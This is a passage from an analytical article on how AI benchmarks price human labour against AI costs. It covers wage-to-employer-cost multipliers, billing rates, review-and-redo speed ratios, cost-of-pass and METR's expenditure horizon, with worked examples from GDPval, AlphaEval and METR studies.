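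The size of the error is unknown. If the experts overstated their hours by 40%, the two errors would cancel and $361 would be the right cost for an expert, though the hours would still be wrong.

Researchers could largely fix this by asking the experts what they earn. For experienced staff who won't say, they could use a higher percentile of the occupation's wages, such as the 75th. To estimate the cost of a typical worker, they would need to time typical workers.

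### From wages to employer cost

The employer cost of an hour's work is the wage plus benefits and payroll taxes. The latest official figures, for June 2026, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). They are averages per hour worked and include payroll taxes under benefits.

| Workers | Wages | Benefits | Total | Total ÷ wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
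| All private industry | $32.82 | $14.07 | $46.89 | 1.43 |
| Full-time, private industry | $36.97 | $17.03 | $54.00 | 1.46 |
| Part-time, private industry | $20.15 | $5.05 | $25.20 | 1.25 |
| State and local government | $40.67 | $25.78 | $66.45 | 1.63 |

Multiplying GDPval's average wage by the full-time figure of 1.46 gives an employer cost of about $78 an hour, or $527 per task. This may be slightly too high, because some benefits, such as health insurance, don't rise in proportion to pay. If benefits were the same $17.03 an hour for everyone, the employer cost would be $71 an hour. The true figure is probably between $71 and $78.

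The share of benefits is easy to misread. In private industry, benefits make up 30% of total compensation, but that doesn't mean that they add 30% to wages. Wages are the other 70%, so the multiplier is

1 / (1 − 0.30) = 1.43

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, may have made this mistake. Their benchmark has 94 tasks from seven companies, and they calculate the cost of human work as

hourly wage × benefit multiplier × hours

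For the United States they use a multiplier of 1.3, which they say they derived from the same official series. This multiplier would be correct if benefits were 23% of compensation. They also test multipliers from 1.2 to 1.4, which does not quite reach 1.43.

An AI model estimated the hours for each AlphaEval task, and practitioners then corrected the estimates. The corrected total was 2,420 hours, worth $154,000 to $231,000, or about $64 to $95 an hour. Using a multiplier of 1.43 would raise the value by 10%, to between $169,000 and $254,000. The practitioners' corrections had a larger effect, since the total without them would have been 3,240 hours, or 34% more.

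The range is supposed to run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of wages, but in five of the six fields the upper dollar value is almost exactly 1.5 times the lower one. Wages for recruiters, financial analysts and software developers are unlikely to have the same relative spread. Setting the limits 20% above and below a single central wage in each field would produce the same ratio, so the range may be a poor measure of how much pay varies.

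Lu and colleagues also priced the work at Beijing salaries, with a multiplier of 1.45 for compulsory social insurance, housing-fund contributions and bonuses. The same 2,420 hours cost between 391,000 and 570,000 yuan. At about 6.85 yuan to the dollar, that is $24 to $34 an hour, a little over a third of the American cost. The choice of country therefore affects the estimate far more than the exact multiplier does.

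Starting with the figures for December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics will leave workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, out of its measure of employer costs. This will change the American multiplier for a reason unrelated to pay, so anyone comparing employer costs over several years will need to allow for it.

### Paid hours and productive hours

Employers pay for holidays and sick days as well as hours at work. For full-time workers in private industry, paid leave costs $4.40 per hour worked, or 12% of the $36.97 wage. If people earn their normal wage while on leave, a year of 2,080 paid hours includes about 1,859 hours at work and 221 hours of leave.

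At $54.00 per hour worked, the average full-time employee costs about $100,400 a year. Suppose a fifth of the time at work goes to training, staff meetings and other activities that aren't part of any particular job.

| Hours counted | Hours per year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 2,080 | $48 |
| Hours at work | 1,859 | $54 |
| Productive hours | 1,487 | $67.50 |

The right rate depends on which hours the human baseline includes. If it includes only time spent on the task, the productive rate gives the full cost of having an employee available to do it. If the hours already include meetings and administration, using the productive rate counts that time twice.

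Paid leave is also easy to count twice. The multiplier of 1.46 already includes it, so a researcher who applies that multiplier should not add a separate allowance for holidays.

### From employer cost to billing rate

A billing rate is the hourly price a client pays a firm or freelancer. To see what determines this rate, suppose a consulting firm pays an analyst GDPval's average wage and spends another $30,000 a year per analyst on office space, software and support staff. The firm bills clients for 70% of the analyst's hours at work and keeps 15% of its fees as profit.

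| Step | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Wage | $54 |
| Add benefits and payroll taxes | $78 |
| Add $30,000 of overheads, spread over 1,859 hours | $94 |
| Spread the cost over billed hours only (÷ 0.70) | $135 |
| Add profit (÷ 0.85) | $159 |

The client pays about three times the analyst's wage, so a 404-minute task would cost $1,069 at the billing rate instead of $361 at the wage. Only the first two rows are based on official data, and real firms vary widely, but the calculation shows why a fee can be far above a wage without an unusually high profit. The largest increase comes from the hours the firm can't bill, when the analyst is writing proposals, training or waiting for the next project.

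A self-employed professional who charges $100 an hour and bills 1,200 hours a year earns $120,000 before expenses. An employee earns about the same at $58 an hour for 2,080 hours, and may get health insurance as well.

### Hourly rates in different studies

The studies in this table use very different hourly rates. The last column shows what GDPval's average 404-minute task would cost at each rate.

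| Study | Hourly rate | What the rate represents | Cost of 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeVal | $3 | Mostly estimated prices for junior office work in China | $20 |
| KNOWS | $15 | Assumed pay for an annotator | $101 |
| Remote Labor Index | $22 | Freelancers' prices divided by their reported hours | $148 |
| GDPval | $54 | Median US wages | $361 |
| AlphaEval | $64–95 | US wages multiplied by 1.3 | $428–643 |
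| METR's baseliners | $50–100 | Pay for attempting test tasks | $337–673 |
| METR's cost comparison | $143.61 | Salary of a Google engineer | $967 |

Gill and colleagues used the $15 figure in KNOWS to estimate what it would cost them to collect a human baseline. They did not intend it as the price of professional work. They paid the same amount to some of the students who helped write their grading programs, and $20 to research assistants. Using $15 as the cost of a professional in a comparison with AI would make AI look much less cost-effective than it is.

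The highest rate comes from METR's original time-horizon study. Kwa and colleagues divided the average salary of a Google L4 engineer by 2,000 hours to get about $143.50 an hour, which implies a salary of about $287,000. Such a high figure probably includes shares and bonuses. Dividing by the official 2,080 hours would have given $138 an hour.

At $143.61 an hour, the rate for a Google engineer, more than 80% of the AI systems' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. But METR paid the baseliners whose times it used $50 to $100 an hour, so the Google rate is 1.4 to 2.9 times theirs. A run that costs 10% as much as the Google engineer costs 14% to 29% as much as a baseliner. At either rate, the AI systems could have spent more on computing in most successful runs and still competed with experts on cost, which is what Kwa and colleagues wanted to find out.

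The mismatch is in the opposite direction from GDPval's. Top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners, so multiplying the baseliners' hours by a Google salary probably overstates what either group would cost. A Google engineer who finished in half the time would cost $71.81 for each baseliner hour replaced, which is within the range METR paid.

Payments to participants can also change for reasons unrelated to the value of their work. METR cut its developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would have lowered a human-to-AI cost ratio based on those payments by two-thirds even if the developers had worked at the same speed.

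### Which rate to use

An employer who wants to know what AI could save should use the employer cost, which is about $78 an hour for GDPval's occupations. But the company saves that money only if it pays for fewer hours. Suppose AI saves each of 20 analysts two hours a week. The total is 40 hours a week, equal to the work of one full-time analyst, who costs about $146,000 a year. If the company keeps all 20, its payroll stays the same, and the benefit depends on what they do with the extra time. Overheads should count only if they fall too, and saving each analyst two hours a week doesn't reduce the rent.

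For a client who would otherwise hire a firm, the right figure is the billing rate multiplied by the hours billed, or the fee if the firm charges a fixed price. A client who used AI instead of a firm that bills $159 an hour would save $1,069 on a 404-minute task, less the cost of the AI system and of the client's own time. If the firm uses AI itself and charges the same fee, the firm keeps the savings.

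Estimates of the value of labour to the whole economy should also start from employer cost. Where employers compete for staff, pay and benefits tend towards the value of what an extra hour of work produces. Billing rates are too high for this purpose because they also cover rent, software and profit. The argument is weaker where one employer dominates a local job market and can pay people less than their work is worth.

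Such totals should be calculated from mean wages and mean hours, not medians. The mean wage for all US workers was $69,770 a year in May 2025, or about $33.50 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). This is well below the average for GDPval's occupations, which its researchers chose partly because they account for so much of the country's pay. Applying GDPval's rate to all work would therefore overstate the value of that work.

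None of these rates measures the value of work that people would buy only if it were cheap. A company that pays $527 in staff costs for one market report might order 100 if AI could write them for a dollar each. Valuing all 100 at the human cost would give $52,700, but the company might be willing to pay only a few dollars for most of them.

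## Pricing the human and the AI on the same basis

Even with the right hourly rate for the human, a cost ratio can mislead if researchers price the AI system on a different basis. Both costs should cover the same work, done to the same standard, and failed attempts should count for both or for neither. Researchers should also either count only the extra cost of one more task for both, or add a share of fixed costs, such as recruitment and software set-up, to both.

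Whether fixed costs are included can change the ratio of human to AI cost by a factor of ten. Suppose a company spends $20,000 connecting an AI system to its files, after which each report costs $2. An analyst costs $15,000 to recruit and train, and then $500 per report. If the company already has both, the next report costs 250 times as much from the analyst as from the AI. If it has neither and expects to need 1,000 reports, spreading the fixed costs over those reports gives $515 per report for the analyst and $22 for the AI, a ratio of 23.

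### Mismatched prices

GDPval's naive cost ratio of 474 for GPT-5 compares the expert's bare wage with the price OpenAI charges for using the model. That price helps pay for OpenAI's computers, electricity and staff, while the wage leaves out the expert's office, laptop and health insurance, so the comparison understates the human's cost. Using the employer cost of about $527 per task instead of the wage would raise the ratio to 692.

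Comparing a consulting firm's fee with the model's usage charge has the opposite effect. At the $159 billing rate worked out earlier, the average GDPval task would cost $1,069, or about 1,400 times GPT-5's 76 cents. But the fee also pays for someone to meet the client, check the work and fix mistakes. A client who uses the model directly has to do this work without the firm.

Zeinali and colleagues counted the AI's costs more strictly in one respect. They charged GLM-5.2 for processors and memory at published prices, including for failed runs, which came to about $1.92 per task. They valued its successful work at the experts' hours multiplied by median wages, an average of $74.19 per task, for a net gain of $72.27. Neither figure includes time spent checking the output. If a company also paid GDPval's average review cost of $86, the gain would become a loss of about $14. This calculation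 is rough because the two studies used different human times and weighted occupations differently, but it shows that leaving out review can affect the result far more than the price of the hardware.

### The review-and-redo ratio

The second ratio that Patwardhan and colleagues give for GDPval, which allows for review and redone work, can be written in general terms. Suppose the model takes M minutes and the expert's review takes R. A share w of the outputs is good enough, and the expert does the other tasks by hand, at H minutes each. The speed ratio is

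H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

For GPT-5, M is about 4.5, R is 109, w is 0.39 and H is 404, which gives the 1.12 calculated earlier.

Dividing the top and bottom by H gives

1 / ((M + R)/H + 1 − w)

As the human time grows, (M + R)/H shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − w), which is 1.64 for GPT-5. A longer human baseline can't raise the ratio above that, because the expert would still have to redo 61% of the tasks.

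The expert spends M + R on every task and saves H on a share w of them, which explains the break-even human time found earlier:

H = (M + R) / w = 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes

The review time is probably too long for ordinary use, because the graders were new to the task and had to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Someone who had given the model the task would already know the brief and have only one deliverable to read. If review took an hour, GPT-5's ratio would rise to 1.30.

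The overall averages reproduce the published ratios for all four models, so the calculation also treats every task as equally likely to need redoing. But the models won most often on tasks of under two hours, so the tasks experts had to redo were longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and GPT-5 wins 50% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 28%. The average human time is still 404 minutes and the average win rate is still 39%, but the time spent redoing work rises from 246 to 278 minutes per task, and the ratio falls to 1.03.

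### Ties and newer models

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work, but their figure of 39.0% for GPT-5 seems to include ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 38.8% when ties count and 35.5% when only clear wins do. Counting ties makes little difference to GPT-5's speed ratio, which is 1.12 with ties and 1.08 without.

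Whether ties count as wins matters much more for GPT-5.2, which won or tied 70.9% of comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%. OpenAI said it was more than 11 times as fast as the experts, so it took up to 37 minutes per task if the human time was still 404 minutes. Its review-and-redo ratio is then 1.53 if ties count as wins and 1.16 if they don't. Ties should count, because an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own.

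The naive speed ratio fell from 90 for GPT-5 to about 11 for GPT-5.2, although the newer model saves an expert more time. GPT-5.2 takes longer to run, but the expert has to redo much less of its work.

The latest available GDPval win rate is from April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. It gives no running time or cost per task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, gives no GDPval win rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on an adapted version of GDPval and scored it about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. This figure can't be used as w because it compares two AI models, while w compares a model with an expert.

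### Changing the human baseline

The ratios in this table were calculated from published averages, with ties counted. For GPT-5.5, the calculations assume a running time of 37 minutes (the upper limit for GPT-5.2) and the same 109-minute review.

| Human baseline | Minutes | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' stated times | 404 | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| Stated times 24% too high, as in APEX-Agents | 326 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
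| Stated times almost a third too low, as in FrontierFinance | 590 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| GDPval's other published average | 569 | 1.24 | 2.45 |
| Stated times plus a review of the human's work | 404 + 109 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

The break-even human time falls from 291 minutes for GPT-5 to 172 minutes for GPT-5.5, so an error in the experts' stated times is much less likely to eliminate the saving from using the newer model.

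The saving nevertheless depends more on the human baseline as models improve. If the true human time is 10% longer than stated, GPT-5's ratio rises by 3% and GPT-5.5's by 7%. Less of the error cancels for GPT-5.5 because it leaves less work to redo.

The last row of the table adds the review of human work that GDPval leaves out. If human work also needs a 109-minute review, so does the work that the expert redoes after rejecting the AI's version:

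(404 + 109) / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × (404 + 109)) = 1.20

Adding the review to the numerator but leaving it out for redone work would give 1.43, which would replace a bias against the AI with a larger one in its favour.

### When wages cancel out

The naive cost ratio rises in proportion to the hourly rate, but the review-and-redo cost ratio hardly changes, because a higher rate raises the cost of the original task and the cost of reviewing and redoing the work by the same proportion. This table uses GPT-5's 39% win rate and applies each rate to all human time.

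| Human rate | Human cost per task | Naive cost ratio | Review-and-redo cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $361 | 474 | 1.18 |
| Median wage plus 30% | $469 | 616 | 1.18 |
| Employer cost | $527 | 692 | 1.18 |
| Billing rate | $1,069 | 1,400 | 1.18 |

Only the model's cost of 76 cents stays fixed when pay rises, and it is too small to affect the second ratio. A company checking whether AI would save it money on such tasks can therefore worry less about the exact wage and more about the hours and the win rate.

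Wages no longer cancel out if the reviewer earns more than the person who would otherwise do the work. If a senior colleague checked GPT-5's output at twice GDPval's hourly rate for reviews, the cost ratio would fall to 0.92, so using the model would cost more than doing the task by hand. The saving disappears at about 1.6 times GDPval's rate.

The usage charge also matters little for newer models. If GPT-5.5 cost $10 per task, about 13 times as much as GPT-5, its review-and-redo cost ratio would still be about 2.4.

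### Preferred or merely acceptable

The ratio counts the AI's work as a failure whenever a grader prefers the expert's version. Few employers judge people this strictly. If two equally skilled experts did the same tasks, each would lose about half the comparisons, ignoring ties, yet most clients would accept either version.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use. If the expert redid only those, the speed ratio would be

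404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404) = 2.2

instead of 1.12. This change in the standard of quality affects GPT-5's ratio more than any of the human baselines in the table above. An employer who needs work as good as an experienced expert's should use the lower ratio, and one who needs a usable draft should use the higher one. For the higher ratio, the human time should also be the time needed to produce a usable draft, which may be well under 404 minutes.

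None of these figures include the cost of serious mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic ones, and each one they missed caused $10,000 of damage, the average cost would be about $18 per task, which would lower the cost ratio from 1.18 to 1.11. People make disastrous mistakes too, but nobody rated the human deliverables in the same way, so there is no matching figure for them.

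### Cost per accepted deliverable

A comparison can account for both human and AI failures by using the average cost of getting one piece of work that passes. If each attempt costs C and independently passes with probability p, a buyer needs 1/p attempts on average and spends an average of C/p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to compare AI models with human experts on mathematics, science and other test questions. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and answers correctly a fifth of the time has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents. For people, the paper assumed that a qualified expert almost always answers correctly, so the cost-of-pass is the cost of the expert's time. It based the expert's time and pay on how each set of questions was created where possible, and otherwise on sources such as contest rules and tutoring rates.

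They then found the cheapest way to get each answer, whether from a model or a person. With OpenAI's o3-mini and a human expert available, the average cost on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, was $2.03 per problem. The published results are consistent with a human cost of about $20 for each of the 30 problems. If so, nearly all of the $2.03 comes from paying a person to solve the three problems that o3-mini never solved. Halving the human cost would then nearly halve the average, with no change in the model's performance or price.

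The formula also assumes that buyers can recognise a correct answer for free. This is nearly true of a contest problem with a known answer, but not of a market report. Checking adds R to every attempt, so the average time per accepted AI deliverable is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 this is 291 minutes, which is also the break-even human time. Patwardhan and colleagues use it for a third ratio, in which the expert keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough:

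404 / 291 = 1.39

This assumes that every new attempt has a 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, trying again would only waste the reviewer's time. On the other hand, a reviewer can point out what was wrong and will probably check the second version faster.

Human work needs the same calculation. Suppose a company accepts nine out of ten deliverables from its experts and reviews them all at GDPval's prices. Each accepted deliverable costs

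($361 + $86) / 0.9 = $497

while GPT-5's cost ($0.76 + $86) / 0.39 = $222. The cost ratio is 2.2, compared with 1.6 if the human work needs no review and never fails. The 90% acceptance rate is only an example, and it would have to come from the same test of quality as the AI's.

Counting failed attempts nearly doubles the cost of human work on the longer tasks in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found that people worked an average of 4.5 hours per attempt on these tasks but 8.8 hours per success. At $100 an hour, that is $450 per attempt and $880 per success. An AI system that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time would cost $20 per success, so the human would cost 44 times as much when failures count on both sides. That ratio would be 22.5 if only the AI's failures counted and 88 if only the human's did.

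### AI costs per hour of human work

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the AI's cost on a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that readers can compare with wages. If a system costs $26 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its rate is $13 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord compared hourly costs using a METR chart that shows how AI systems' time horizons rise with spending per task. The lowest rate for a human software engineer was about $120 an hour, while the lowest rates for the AI systems ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. The AI systems cost more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

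These figures, published in December 2025, are now old, and some were doubtful at the time. Ord notes that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, so the true rates could be several times lower. The method may also exaggerate the cost of long tasks. A two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, so reaching it can require spending far more than a typical two-hour task costs.

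Ord points out that $350 an hour is a lot for an agent that fails half the time. Adjusting for failures at a 50% horizon doubles the AI's hourly cost, so GPT-5's $13 becomes $26. But METR's human baseliners succeeded in only 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks. If the engineer had the same success rate, $120 an hour would become $235 per hour of successful work. The engineer would cost about nine times as much as GPT-5 whether both figures are adjusted for failures or neither is.

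### Comparing whole budgets

Some work has no clear pass mark, because spending more keeps improving the result. A note by METR (2026) describes one solution, which is to choose a target score and find the lowest cost at which each AI system reaches it. This method gives no finite cost for a system that never reaches the target, however cheap it is on easier work.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes comparing the progress that people and AI agents make with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress. On smaller budgets, the agent makes more progress. The method measures wages, AI usage and the computing cost of experiments in dollars, a common unit that hours alone can't provide.

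METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

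Errors in the human cost affect the horizon more than they affect the estimated improvement. Suppose an agent improves the training time by 1% for $1,000 and by 1.2% for $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, people also achieve 1.2% for $3,000, so the horizon is $3,000. If human work cost half as much, and the agent's progress were linear between those two points, the horizon would fall by 57%, to about $1,290. The improvement at that point would fall by only about a seventh, to 1.03%.

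The human and AI costs in METR's own example may not be fully comparable. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because the agents had continuous access to four computers with expensive AI chips. The $2,500 for human progress is a labour cost, and if it leaves out the computing that contributors used for their own experiments, it understates both the cost of human progress and the agents' expenditure horizons.
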